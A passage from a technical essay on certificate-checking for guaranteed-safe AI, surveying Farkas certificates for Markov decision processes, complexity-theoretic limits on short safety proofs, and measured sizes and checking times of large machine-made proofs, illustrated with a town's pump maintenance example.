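*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) derives certificates from Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. According to the lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are always suitable numbers by which to multiply the inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction. So there is something simple to check in either case, the solution if there is one and the multipliers if there isn't.

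The size of a Farkas certificate depends on the claim. To prove that the probability of failure is at most some limit under every policy, the prover supplies one number per state, and the conditions are those for V with c set to zero. To prove that at least one policy stays within the limit, the prover supplies one number per state-action pair. In both cases a certificate exists exactly when the claim is true, provided that every policy eventually brings the system to one of two final states. Models that don't meet this condition need some preparation first.

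Funke and colleagues also considered how small a certificate can be. Part of the model can be enough to prove that a probability is at least some amount, but finding the smallest sufficient part is NP-complete, even for models without actions or loops. Nobody knows an algorithm for this that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding any valid certificate is therefore much easier than finding the smallest one.

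In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues removed the restriction on models. Their certificates for upper bounds again need only one number per state. Lower bounds are harder because if two states lead only to each other, the equations hold for any value the two share. A prover could therefore claim that the system is certain to reach a goal that it can never reach. To prevent this, certificates for lower bounds include a second number for each state, a rank that limits its distance from the goal. The town needs only an upper bound on the probability of failure, so one number per state is enough.

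These certificates cover the probability of ever reaching a state. That probability isn't useful if every pump is certain to fail eventually, but engineers can add a clock to the model and stop it after 24 hours. The certificate is then the original pump table, and the model has about 24 times as many states.

### What the measurements show

Chatterjee and colleagues proved their method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used Isabelle/HOL to generate the checker. They extended the model checker Storm to produce certificates and gave it 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory for each test problem. At least one of their two best algorithms produced a valid certificate for 396 of 447 problems. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably because of rounding. Checking the certificates also helped the team find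 bugs in their own code.

Producing a certificate usually made the calculation less than twice as long with exact fractions, and 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time above 10 million. The verified checker took a few seconds for about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for about a million. At 8 bytes each, the values for a million states take up about 8 megabytes, but the checker also has to read the model.

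On the problems that still finished, the verified check took about as long as building the model and finding the certificate combined, roughly doubling the total running time. Some problems no longer finished once the check was added. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI rely on checking a certificate being much faster than finding it, which was far from true here. A better checker could be faster, because this one spends much of its time reading in files, but the solvers are too efficient for checking to become vastly faster than solving on ordinary models.

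More complicated requirements make certificates larger. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, certify several requirements at once, for example that a server handles every request with a probability above 0.9 and that the probability of failure stays below 0.01. The certificate grows in proportion to the model but exponentially with the number of requirements. One preparatory step finds the groups of states in which the system can remain forever. Certifying this step added less than 25 per cent to its running time for about 88 per cent of 167 models. In the worst cases, many of them with more than 15 million states, certification nearly doubled the time or did not finish. Certifying the requirements themselves often took at most twice as long as an uncertified calculation, with some much slower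 exceptions.

Sometimes the solver reaches its limit before the checker does. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) describes a checker, also verified in Isabelle/HOL, that handled linear programs with tens of thousands of constraints. On larger systems, the solver could not find an exact solution to check.

### Verifying the solver instead

Kohlen and colleagues proved the solver itself correct instead of using certificates. They verified interval iteration in Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics down to low-level code, including the rounding. On 49 problems with between 1 million and 100 million states, the verified solver was about as fast as the unverified ones and never reached the 10-minute time limit. These times cover only the iteration, and unverified software still built and prepared the models.

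So a trusted program can solve larger models from scratch than the verified checker of Chatterjee and colleagues could comfortably check. For models of this kind, the town wouldn't need an untrusted prover. Certificates do let developers change the solver without redoing any proofs, which matters if the prover is an AI that searches in ways nobody can verify. But Kohlen and colleagues warn that the speed of checking "might be fundamentally limited", because the checker has to read the entire model.

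### The length of the list

Storage and checking time both depend on the length of the list of V's values, which grows exponentially with the number of components. For the 3.5 billion joint states of twenty pumps, the list would fill 28 gigabytes. If the verified checker still needed 30 seconds per million states, one check would take about 29 hours, which is longer than the period the certificate covers.

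The number of transitions grows even faster. A single pump has six transitions, with two from working, three from degraded and one from failed. Twenty independent pumps together have 6 to the power of 20, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A more efficient checker could avoid most of this work by averaging over one pump at a time, but it would still have to process every joint state.

The prover can shorten the list by leaving out unlikely states. The checker then gives every missing state the value 1, as if the network had already failed, which can only raise the bound. With twenty independent pumps that all start in working order, the probability that seven or more are degraded or failed at once at any point in the day is below one in 10,000. Only about 3 million joint states have six or fewer pumps degraded or failed, so the prover could leave out more than 99.9 per cent of the list. The saving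 is smaller over longer horizons and with less reliable pumps. The shorter list also still grows rapidly with the size of the network, because a larger network has more pumps degraded or failed at any one time. Chatterjee and colleagues plan to extend their certificates to methods that explore only part of a model.

Faster computers don't help much either. If the checker has to visit every state, making it a thousand times faster lets it handle only about six more pumps. Forty pumps have about 12 billion billion joint states, too many to list on any computer. For a network of that size, V has to be written compactly, for example as a formula based on the number of degraded pumps, and the checker has to confirm the inequalities without visiting every state.

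## Why compactly described models can have no short certificates

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives strong reasons to doubt that even a very clever prover can always find a compact formula for V in systems as large as the one with forty pumps. Some models with short descriptions almost certainly have true safety bounds that no short, quickly checkable proof can establish.

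### Describing a model without listing its states

An engineer would describe a network of twenty pumps by giving each pump a variable for its condition, writing down the rules by which the variables change, and specifying which combinations count as a network failure, rather than by listing all 3.5 billion joint states. Such a description is called a succinct model. Doubling the number of pumps roughly doubles its length but squares the number of states. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes this system, but a full list needs about 10 million transition probabilities.

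Modellers use many notations to describe models compactly. In a Bayesian network, for instance, each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the values of a few other variables. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk point out in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that the main notations for planning problems translate into one another with only a moderate increase in length, so results about one usually hold for the others.

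Checking V on a listed model takes time proportional to the length of the list, which is exponential in the length of the short description of the same model. Liberatore notes that problems on listed models look easier only because the list makes the input so long. Fast checking for the town therefore depends on whether a checker can work from the short description without expanding it into the full list.

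### Deciding whether a risk is below a limit

In complexity theory, a program counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. A certificate counts as short if its length has the same kind of limit.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast program can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has a short certificate that a fast program can check. One example is whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true. Those values are the certificate. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every no answer has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one of them, because values that make the formula true prove that the answer is no. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate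 that covers every yes answer to this question.

The town needs certificates for the yes answers to "Is the risk at most 1 in 10,000?" If such certificates always existed for succinct models, this question would be in NP, but it appears to be harder than that. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of an exponentially large set of possibilities pass some fast test. One example is whether a formula is true for more than half of all choices of values for its variables. A question is PP-complete if it is in PP and a fast program can translate every other question in PP into it.

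Deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds a threshold is PP-complete, with or without observations, according to *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018). *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) gives a proof even for very simple networks, in which "and" is the only logical connective.

Liberatore proves the same for evaluating a succinct policy in a succinct Markov decision process over a moderate number of steps. The proof encodes a counting problem in a small model. Given any Boolean formula with n variables, the system tosses a fair coin at each step to set one variable, and after n steps it fails if the values make the formula true. If m of the 2ⁿ possible assignments make it true, the failure probability is m/2ⁿ. With 60 variables the model still fits on a page, but its failure probability depends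 on more than a billion billion cases.

The same construction works for the town's limit with an added first step, in which the system stops safely with probability 4,999 in 5,000 and otherwise carries on as before. The failure probability is then at most 1 in 10,000 exactly when the formula is true for at most half of all choices.

### Why some true bounds have no short proof

Suppose that every true bound in every succinct model had a short certificate that a fast program could check. By the construction above, every true claim that a formula holds for at most half of all choices would also have one. Deciding whether such claims are true is as hard as any problem in PP, a class that stays the same when yes and no answers are swapped. Every problem in PP would therefore be in NP.

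PP contains co-NP, so every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Setting the limit to zero shows this directly, because the coin-tossing system can fail if and only if its formula is satisfiable.

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of questions that begins with NP and co-NP. Higher levels contain questions of the form "Is there an x such that for every y …?", with one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" at each level. Most specialists think that every level contains questions that the level below does not. If all unsatisfiable formulas had short proofs, the whole hierarchy would collapse into NP, contradicting that view.

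Toda's theorem leads to the same conclusion from PP as a whole. As Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), a fast program that could get instant answers to counting questions could answer every question in the hierarchy. Instant answers to questions in PP would work just as well. If all answers to questions in PP had short certificates, the prover could write down the answers the program needs, each with its certificate. Together, these would form a short certificate for any question in the hierarchy.

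The argument does not depend on how the prover works, so not even a superhuman AI could find a short proof where none exists. The limit applies to written certificates, but a checker that questions the prover and makes random choices can avoid it.

Nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. A proof would also settle the open problem of whether P and NP differ. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and then OpenAI's AI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result is what specialists expected, but it doesn't settle the original question. A month earlier, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related assumption that a standard version of the satisfiability problem takes exponential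 time.

A disproof would be a reason to be less confident in such conjectures. It would also mean that some proofs of unsatisfiability can be shorter than people expected, since a record of the faster algorithm's run is a proof. But a less-than-exponential length can still grow faster than any polynomial, so a disproof would not refute the case against universal short certificates.

### Short certificates that take long to check

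A certificate can also be short but slow to check. Suppose the prover writes V as a compact formula, and each state has only a few possible successors. The checker can then quickly test the inequality for any one state, but the inequality has to hold for every state. Liberatore shows that checking a compactly written value function, which gives the exact expected reward from each state, is co-NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP.

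The proof uses a very short certificate, a function that is zero everywhere. In a model where a state counts as good if it makes a given formula true, this function is correct only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The upper bounds used for the pumps have the same problem. V must equal 1 in every failed state, so "V is zero everywhere" is a valid certificate only if there are no failed states. A single failed state refutes it, but confirming it may require checking every combination of the variables.

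The prover can add a proof that the inequalities hold everywhere. That proof may be short when V has a convenient form, such as a sum with one term per pump, but it can't always be short, or the hierarchy would collapse again. Some compact policies probably have no compact value function, which Liberatore infers from another standard assumption about complexity classes. The prover might still find a compact upper bound for such a policy, but that bound would overstate the risk.

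### Slack, people and observations

The town could buy better pumps to bring the true risk far below the limit. This would help a lot if every uncertainty in the model had a probability. The questions that make PP hard depend on tiny differences, such as whether a formula is true for exactly half of all choices or for one more than half. When the risk is well below the limit, simulation can usually show that it is, though only as statistical evidence and not as a proof.

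Slack doesn't help in the worst cases once the model contains nondeterminism. Suppose the residents' demand for water, rather than coin tosses, sets the formula's variables. If any pattern of demand makes the formula true, the worst-case failure probability is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Proving even a bound of 1 in 2 then requires proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. The town learns little from simulating random patterns of demand, because as few as one pattern in a billion billion may cause the failure. This is a difficulty for the proposals, because Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using nondeterminism to model people, the hardest part of the world to model.

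Observations cause a similar difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fixed proportion, as Huggins recounts. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook page on artint.info, says that the problem is hard for any fixed error below 0.5. An answer of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the truth, so no fast method can reliably improve on this guess unless P equals NP. Allowing randomised methods helps little, because they could succeed only if randomised programs could solve all problems in NP quickly.

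The town has this problem if the AI has to infer the condition of hidden parts from sensor readings. If the model produces the observed combination of readings only once in a billion histories, a simulation would have to run about a billion histories to get one that matches. The problem doesn't arise if the sensors show the full condition of every pump, because the certificate can then start from the observed state and ignore the past.

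### Finding a policy

So far the policy was given, but the prover usually has to find one as well, which can be harder still. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME is the class it can answer in exponential time. According to Littman and colleagues, deciding whether a succinct Markov decision process has a good enough policy is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if the policy has to finish within a moderate number of steps. The general problem provably has no fast algorithm, because EXPTIME is larger than P.

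Even a model whose states are all listed can be a compact description of a much larger one if the horizon is long. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but a model unfolded over a million steps has a million layers. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that finding the best policy is EXPTIME-hard when the horizon is written in digits.

These results mostly concern the prover's work, and a hard search can still produce a short answer. But sometimes the optimal policy has no short description. Liberatore describes a model that generates a random formula and then rewards the policy for correctly declaring whether the formula is satisfiable. A compact version of the optimal policy would be a fast satisfiability solver for formulas of that size. If compact optimal policies always existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

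The town doesn't need the best policy, so it can ask for one that is good enough and fits in a given amount of memory. The prover then has to guess such a policy, and the checker has to evaluate it. Liberatore shows that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP^PP-complete, where NP corresponds to the guess and PP to the evaluation. Even when the prover guesses correctly, the checker still faces a PP-complete evaluation in the worst case.

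### Planning without seeing everything

When the policy can't observe the full state and the horizon has no limit, the search can become impossible in principle. A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether a plan exists whose probability of success exceeds a threshold. Their results also cover infinite-horizon problems in which the policy has to avoid certain states, as well as approximate versions. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), even the simplest case, in which the planner observes nothing, is undecidable.

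The proofs rest on a problem about machines that read a string of symbols and move at random among a few states. The problem is to decide whether any string makes the machine accept with a probability above some threshold. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable*, shows that this is undecidable even for one fixed machine with 11 states, where only the starting probabilities vary, so keeping the model small does not avoid the difficulty.

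Whether a certificate exists can depend on which answer needs proving. If some string's probability of acceptance exceeds the threshold, that string is the certificate, and a checker can work out the probability step by step. But no program can calculate in advance how long the string might have to be. If no string exceeds the threshold, there is sometimes no certificate of any length. No program can settle the question in every case, but one could if certificates always existed, by trying every string and every possible certificate in turn.

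The second case resembles a guarantee against residents who can't see the pumps. The town wants to know that no endless sequence of demand could push the risk above its limit. Two ordinary measures make this problem decidable. The town can restrict the guarantee to 24 hours and finitely many levels of demand, which leaves finitely many sequences. It can also assume, pessimistically, that whoever sets the demand sees everything. The V used for finite models proves a bound against such an opponent, and that bound also holds for residents who see less.

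Undecidability doesn't make a finished policy hard to check either. If the prover finds a finite-memory policy for a listed model, the checker can treat each combination of state and memory as a single state and proceed as before.

### Choosing the model and refusing the rest

All these results describe the hardest members of a class, which nobody has to build. If the twenty pumps are identical and the crew treats them alike, we only need to count how many are in each condition, and there are only 231 possible sets of counts. So a huge number of states doesn't mean a certificate must be long. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which random problems from PP behaved much like random problems from NP, which suggests that heuristics that often work well on NP problems might work here too.

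Designers can't always avoid the hard cases. Huggins describes a fast approximation method by Dagum and Luby that works if none of the network's probabilities is too extreme, and concludes that determinism is "the enemy". Engineering models are full of rules that hold with certainty, such as an interlock that never lets two valves open together. Software is a more serious problem. If outsiders can reach the pumps' control program over a network, the model has to include that program. The claim that no message can make the program shut down the pumps covers every possible message, just as unsatisfiability covers every choice of values. If nobody designed the software for verification, that claim may have no short proof.

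A gate can also reject any claim without a short enough certificate. It will then never accept a false claim, but will reject some true ones. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, describes this trade-off for AI that must attach a proof to each action. The verifier stays fast, but the AI can't carry out safe actions whose proofs are too long.

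Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that some loss is unavoidable for a system that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer. They construct a program that asks the system whether the program itself will halt. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, so a system that never errs can't answer yes. The program therefore halts, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that the result depends on their strict definitions. Missing such a contrived case wouldn't hurt the town. It would lose much more if the best maintenance policies had very long proofs.

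A refusal reduces usefulness without reducing safety only if what happens afterward is acceptable. Pumps still wear out if nobody services them, so the town needs a fallback, such as a fixed maintenance rota, that is simple enough to have its own certificate.

### Arguments that no AI can be verified

Some writers make a much broader argument from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Their example is a program that runs another program and then does something unsafe. The combined program is unsafe exactly when the other program halts, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem.

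CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives much the same reply that Omohundro gave sceptics, which is that engineers verify particular programs. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers have proved an operating system correct. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and assumed that a superintelligent AI might run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that developers could build the AI not to do so. It grants that the consequences of complicated programs may still be hard to predict in practice. The reply refutes the general impossibility claim, but it doesn't help anyone find a proof for a particular AI.

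Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to finite systems and concludes that no verifier can be sound (never accept an unsafe system), complete (recognise every safe one) and tractable (always finish quickly) at once. He accepts that the safety of a single fixed finite system is decidable, but says that checking it may be intractable in the worst case. This doesn't rule out guaranteed-safe proposals, because a gate that refuses hard cases is already incomplete.

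The paper also argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI will remain safe after it modifies itself. A gate doesn't need to decide this, because it can keep each new version switched off until the prover supplies a certificate for that version. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this option but notes that it causes delay. The paper's strongest claim is that an evolving system can fool every bounded verifier that accepts faultless evidence, but this covers only verifiers that examine behaviour on finitely many inputs, as testing does. A proof checker works from the text of the program, and one short proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

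## Measured sizes and checking times of large machine-made proofs

Engineers can't use complexity theory to predict how large the certificate for a particular system will be, because the theory describes worst cases. People have measured many machine-made proofs, which range from under a kilobyte to more than two petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Checking a small proof can take millionths of a second, but checking the largest ones took about as much computation as finding them, or more.

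### Short proofs attached to programs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) applies the idea to Linux. Users can load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could compromise the whole machine, so the kernel analyses each one first. It tracks the possible range of each number separately, which is simple but leads it to reject some safe programs.

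For example, a program writes a block of n bytes into an 800-byte buffer, then a second block of at most 800 − n bytes directly after it. The two blocks always fit. The kernel calculates that the second block starts somewhere between byte 0 and byte 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long, so it rejects the program because the block might end at byte 1,600. With proof-carrying code, the kernel instead writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the block runs past the end of the buffer. A solver outside the kernel then searches for a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof in this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and its crucial step is that n + (800 − n) = 800.

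The kernel checks 98.6 per cent of such certificates in about 12 to 13 microseconds each. The others have a median size of 5.4 kilobytes, and the new checker, Keel, takes a median of 55 microseconds to check them. Cai and colleagues proved that Keel's running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input. Keel also counts down a budget as it works and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out, so nobody can block the kernel with an endless proof.

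An earlier checker for the same certificates shows that a fairly small program can still be unsafe to trust. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf*, proposed adding it to Linux, with a limit of 8 megabytes per proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in its roughly 5,000 lines of code. They exploited one to forge a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any claim.

These certificates are small partly because each one fills a single gap in an analysis that the kernel otherwise does itself. An earlier project, ExoBPF, also tried proof-carrying code for Linux, but its proofs were very large and the team disbanded.

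### Proofs that no solution exists

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, and that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825.

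A computer can check in a second that a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers is valid, but the proof that no valid colouring exists for the first 7,825 fills almost 200 terabytes. The needle in Dalrymple's haystack comparison is like the colouring, because one object settles the question. A guarantee that no pattern of demand can bring down the pumps is like the claim that no colouring exists, because both require showing that the haystack contains no needle.

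To prove it, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of some numbers in advance. In each case, a solver derived and recorded facts of the form "these numbers can't all have these colours" until it reached a contradiction. For each recorded fact, a checker assumes the opposite and follows the forced consequences until they contradict something already established. The record of an exhaustive search is about as long as the search itself, so checking can't be vastly faster than searching. The search took about 35,000 hours of processor time and the check about 16,000.

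Compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes, which was still too large to share, so the team published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the proof, which takes about 13,000 hours, and then check it. The list is almost 3,000 times smaller than the uncompressed proof, but regenerating the proof nearly doubles the work of checking.

Their checker was not formally verified. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the proof, using a verified checker. Regenerating the proof took 508 processor-days. It took another 871 processor-days to add hints, which list the earlier facts each step relies on so that the checker doesn't have to search for them. The hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified check then took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof.

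*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) solved an even larger problem. The fifth Schur number is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that a, b and a + b never all share a colour. It is 160, and the hard part was again proving that 161 is impossible. The search took just over 14 processor-years, adding the hints took 20.5, and the verified check took 15.6. With hints, the compressed proof occupies 2.18 petabytes. Heule concluded that people can now validate any result from such solvers with "reasonable overhead", however large the proof.

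That may be reasonable for a theorem, but not for a certificate that has to be ready every hour.

These measurements are almost ten years old, and adding hints has since become much less of a burden because newer solvers write the hints themselves. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes the overhead of checking its proofs as very small. But the checker still has to read every step. A better search can help with this by shortening the proof. Heule, Kullmann and Marek first expected to need 300,000 hours for the Pythagorean triples problem, and they cut this to 35,000 by improving the rules for splitting cases. Since the proof records the search, it presumably became much shorter as well.

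### Certified counting

Model counting comes closest to the probabilities in a safety specification. A model counter counts the assignments of true and false to a formula's variables that make the formula true. In weighted counting, each variable has a probability of being true, and the result is the probability that the formula is true. Engineers could in principle write "the network fails within 24 hours" as such a formula if the policy is fixed and every uncertainty has a probability.

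Suppose that each of three pumps is out of order with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that the network fails if pump 1 is out together with at least one of the other two. A counter rewrites this as "pump 1 is out, and either pump 2 is out, or pump 2 works and pump 3 is out". The probability is then easy to calculate:

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.019

The calculation is valid because the rewritten formula, called a circuit, follows two rules. Parts joined by "and" share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. Parts joined by "or" can't both be true, so their probabilities add. Once a counter has found a circuit, a program can calculate the probability in a single pass, however many combinations the circuit covers. The certificate is the circuit plus a proof that it is equivalent to the original formula.

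Bryant and colleagues built the first formally verified system for certifying model counts, both weighted and unweighted. They tested it on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition. The counter finished 123 of them within its 4,000-second time limit, and the team fully certified 111, though with a faster, unverified checker. Producing and checking the certificate took a median of 12.5 times as long as building the circuit used for counting. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes.

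*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, October 2026) reports a faster check, which turns each count into a theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It takes about a quarter as long as the verified checker by Bryant and colleagues, partly because the proofs are shortened and partly because it tests 63 of the formula's conditions at once. On the same 180 formulas, it produced 96 theorems. Counting took a median of 3.5 seconds, producing the proof 30.3 seconds, and the Lean run 15.7 seconds, much of it start-up time. One certificate, at 126.9 gigabytes, was too large to check within an hour. Fichte and Szeider also found that a single faulty line of code made the fast, unverified checker report a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates.

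Their largest result concerns Latin squares, square grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. There are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares with eight rows. The certificates for this count take up 7.9 terabytes. Counting took 10 hours, producing the proofs 135 hours and checking them 90 hours. For seven rows, the certificates take up only 0.7 gigabytes, and checking takes about a minute. One more row made the certificates about 11,000 times larger. The number of squares grew by a factor of almost two million, so the circuits do compress the problem, but the certificates still grow very quickly.

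| Proof | Certificate size | Search | Preparing the proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux programs, largest 1.4% of certificates (Cai and colleagues) | 5.4 KB (median) | not reported | not reported | 0.000055 seconds (median) |
| Latin squares with 7 rows (Fichte and Szeider) | 0.7 GB | 4 seconds | 27 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Latin squares with 8 rows (Fichte and Szeider) | 7.9 TB | 10 hours | 135 hours | 90 hours |
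| Pythagorean triples, unverified checker (Heule and colleagues) | almost 200 TB | 35,000 hours | part of the search | 16,000 hours |
| Pythagorean triples, verified checker (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*) | 389 TB | 12,000 hours, to regenerate the proof | 21,000 hours | 63,000 hours |
| Schur number five (Heule) | 2.18 PB, compressed | 123,000 hours | 180,000 hours | 137,000 hours |

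The town might not need everything these certificates prove. An exact count requires proof that the formula implies the circuit and that the circuit implies the formula. For an upper limit on risk, engineers could write a formula for "the network does not fail", build a circuit for it, and prove only that every case in the circuit is safe. If the circuit missed some safe cases, the town would only overestimate the risk.

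This is the easier direction. Fichte and Szeider's program checks it directly from the circuit, without a separate proof, whereas the other direction takes 77 per cent of the checking time in the median case. Bryant and colleagues also proved this direction for seven formulas for which they could not produce a full proof. However, the circuit may still be enormous, and residents' unpredictable demand doesn't fit into a plain count, because it has no probabilities.

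### A small kernel or a fast check

Proof assistants such as Lean rely on a kernel, a small program that checks every step of every proof. Fichte and Szeider measured how much slower it is to rely on the kernel alone. The kernel took 24 seconds to check a proof of only 99 steps, which counted the ways to cover a four-by-four board with dominoes. When Lean first compiled the checking program to machine code, the same check took 0.016 seconds. On a six-by-six board, the kernel ran out of memory at 64 gigabytes.

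Fichte and Szeider therefore used the fast method for their large results, including the Latin squares, but it requires people to trust Lean's compiler and the software that runs the compiled code, as well as the kernel. It takes extra work to build a checker that is both small enough to read in an afternoon and fast enough for terabytes of proof. Cai and colleagues did this for Linux by proving their C code correct line by line, although they still have to trust the C compiler.

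### Certificates for neural networks

The town's maintenance policy may be a neural network, and many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which of the two each unit does reduces the whole network to linear equations. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases and shows for each that the inequalities describing unsafe behaviour have no solution. Farkas' lemma, which also provides certificates for Markov decision processes, supplies a short proof for each case, but every additional unit can double the number of cases.

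*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers need certificates because they are large, highly optimised programs that are hard to prove correct. Marabou, a well-known verifier, has a built-in proof checker, but the checker calculates with rounded numbers. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified checker for such proofs. Guaranteed-safe AI would need both probabilistic guarantees and certificates. The newer verifiers give probabilistic guarantees but still lack certificates, as the same paper points out.

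Some recent work has reduced checking times. *PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that learns from each case it rules out, so that it can skip similar ones. A competing verifier, NeuralSAT, solved more problems and was faster. However, PICID produced proofs for more of the problems in which the network was safe, and its proofs took much less time to check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned but the final proof doesn't need. The best method makes proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while verification takes 7 to 20 per cent longer. This trade is worthwhile when the prover has plenty of computing power and the checker does not. Even so, the paper describes proofs of this kind as "extremely large".

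Other researchers study how much a proof can shrink if people understand how the network works. The simplest way to prove how often a network answers correctly is to run it on every possible input, which gives the exact figure but takes the most computation. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network's inner workings to treat many inputs together, and gives a lower bound on the accuracy.

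*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, and proofs that used less understanding of the network tended to be longer. Several follow-up papers have used the method, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. The 151 networks are tiny, though, and the results don't show that anyone can find a short, useful proof for a network that runs a town's pumps.

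### What AI has made cheaper

Until recently, proving a real program correct took years of human work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving its approximately 8,700 lines of C correct took about 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years.

Keel illustrates how this has changed by November 2026. The three researchers chose the design and the theorems, and Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the code and the proofs, which Lean then checked. The two largest proofs connect the C code to its specification and bound its running time. Together they have about 65,000 lines, which three people would have struggled to write by hand for one technical report.

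But the proofs are still long. The checker that Keel replaces has about 5,000 lines of code, so if Keel is of similar length, it needed about 13 lines of proof per line of code. That is less than for seL4, but the two programs are too different for the comparison to mean much. AI has clearly reduced the human labour of finding proofs, in mathematics as well as in software, as the AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP show. Certificate sizes and checking times have not fallen nearly as much. Checking has become up to about eight times faster for neural networks, about four times faster for counting, and 1.3 times faster for Linux programs. Adding one row to the Latin squares would increase checking time by a larger factor than any of these.

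AI may help more by finding arguments that make most of the certificate unnecessary. Fichte and Szeider counted only Latin squares whose first row and first column are in order, because a short general proof shows that the full number is 8! × 7! (about 203 million) times as large. They then used a second symmetry to reduce the work. People supplied these ideas, but an AI prover might find similar ones for other systems. This only works if the system has such regularities, as a system of twenty identical pumps does.

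### How ARIA changed course

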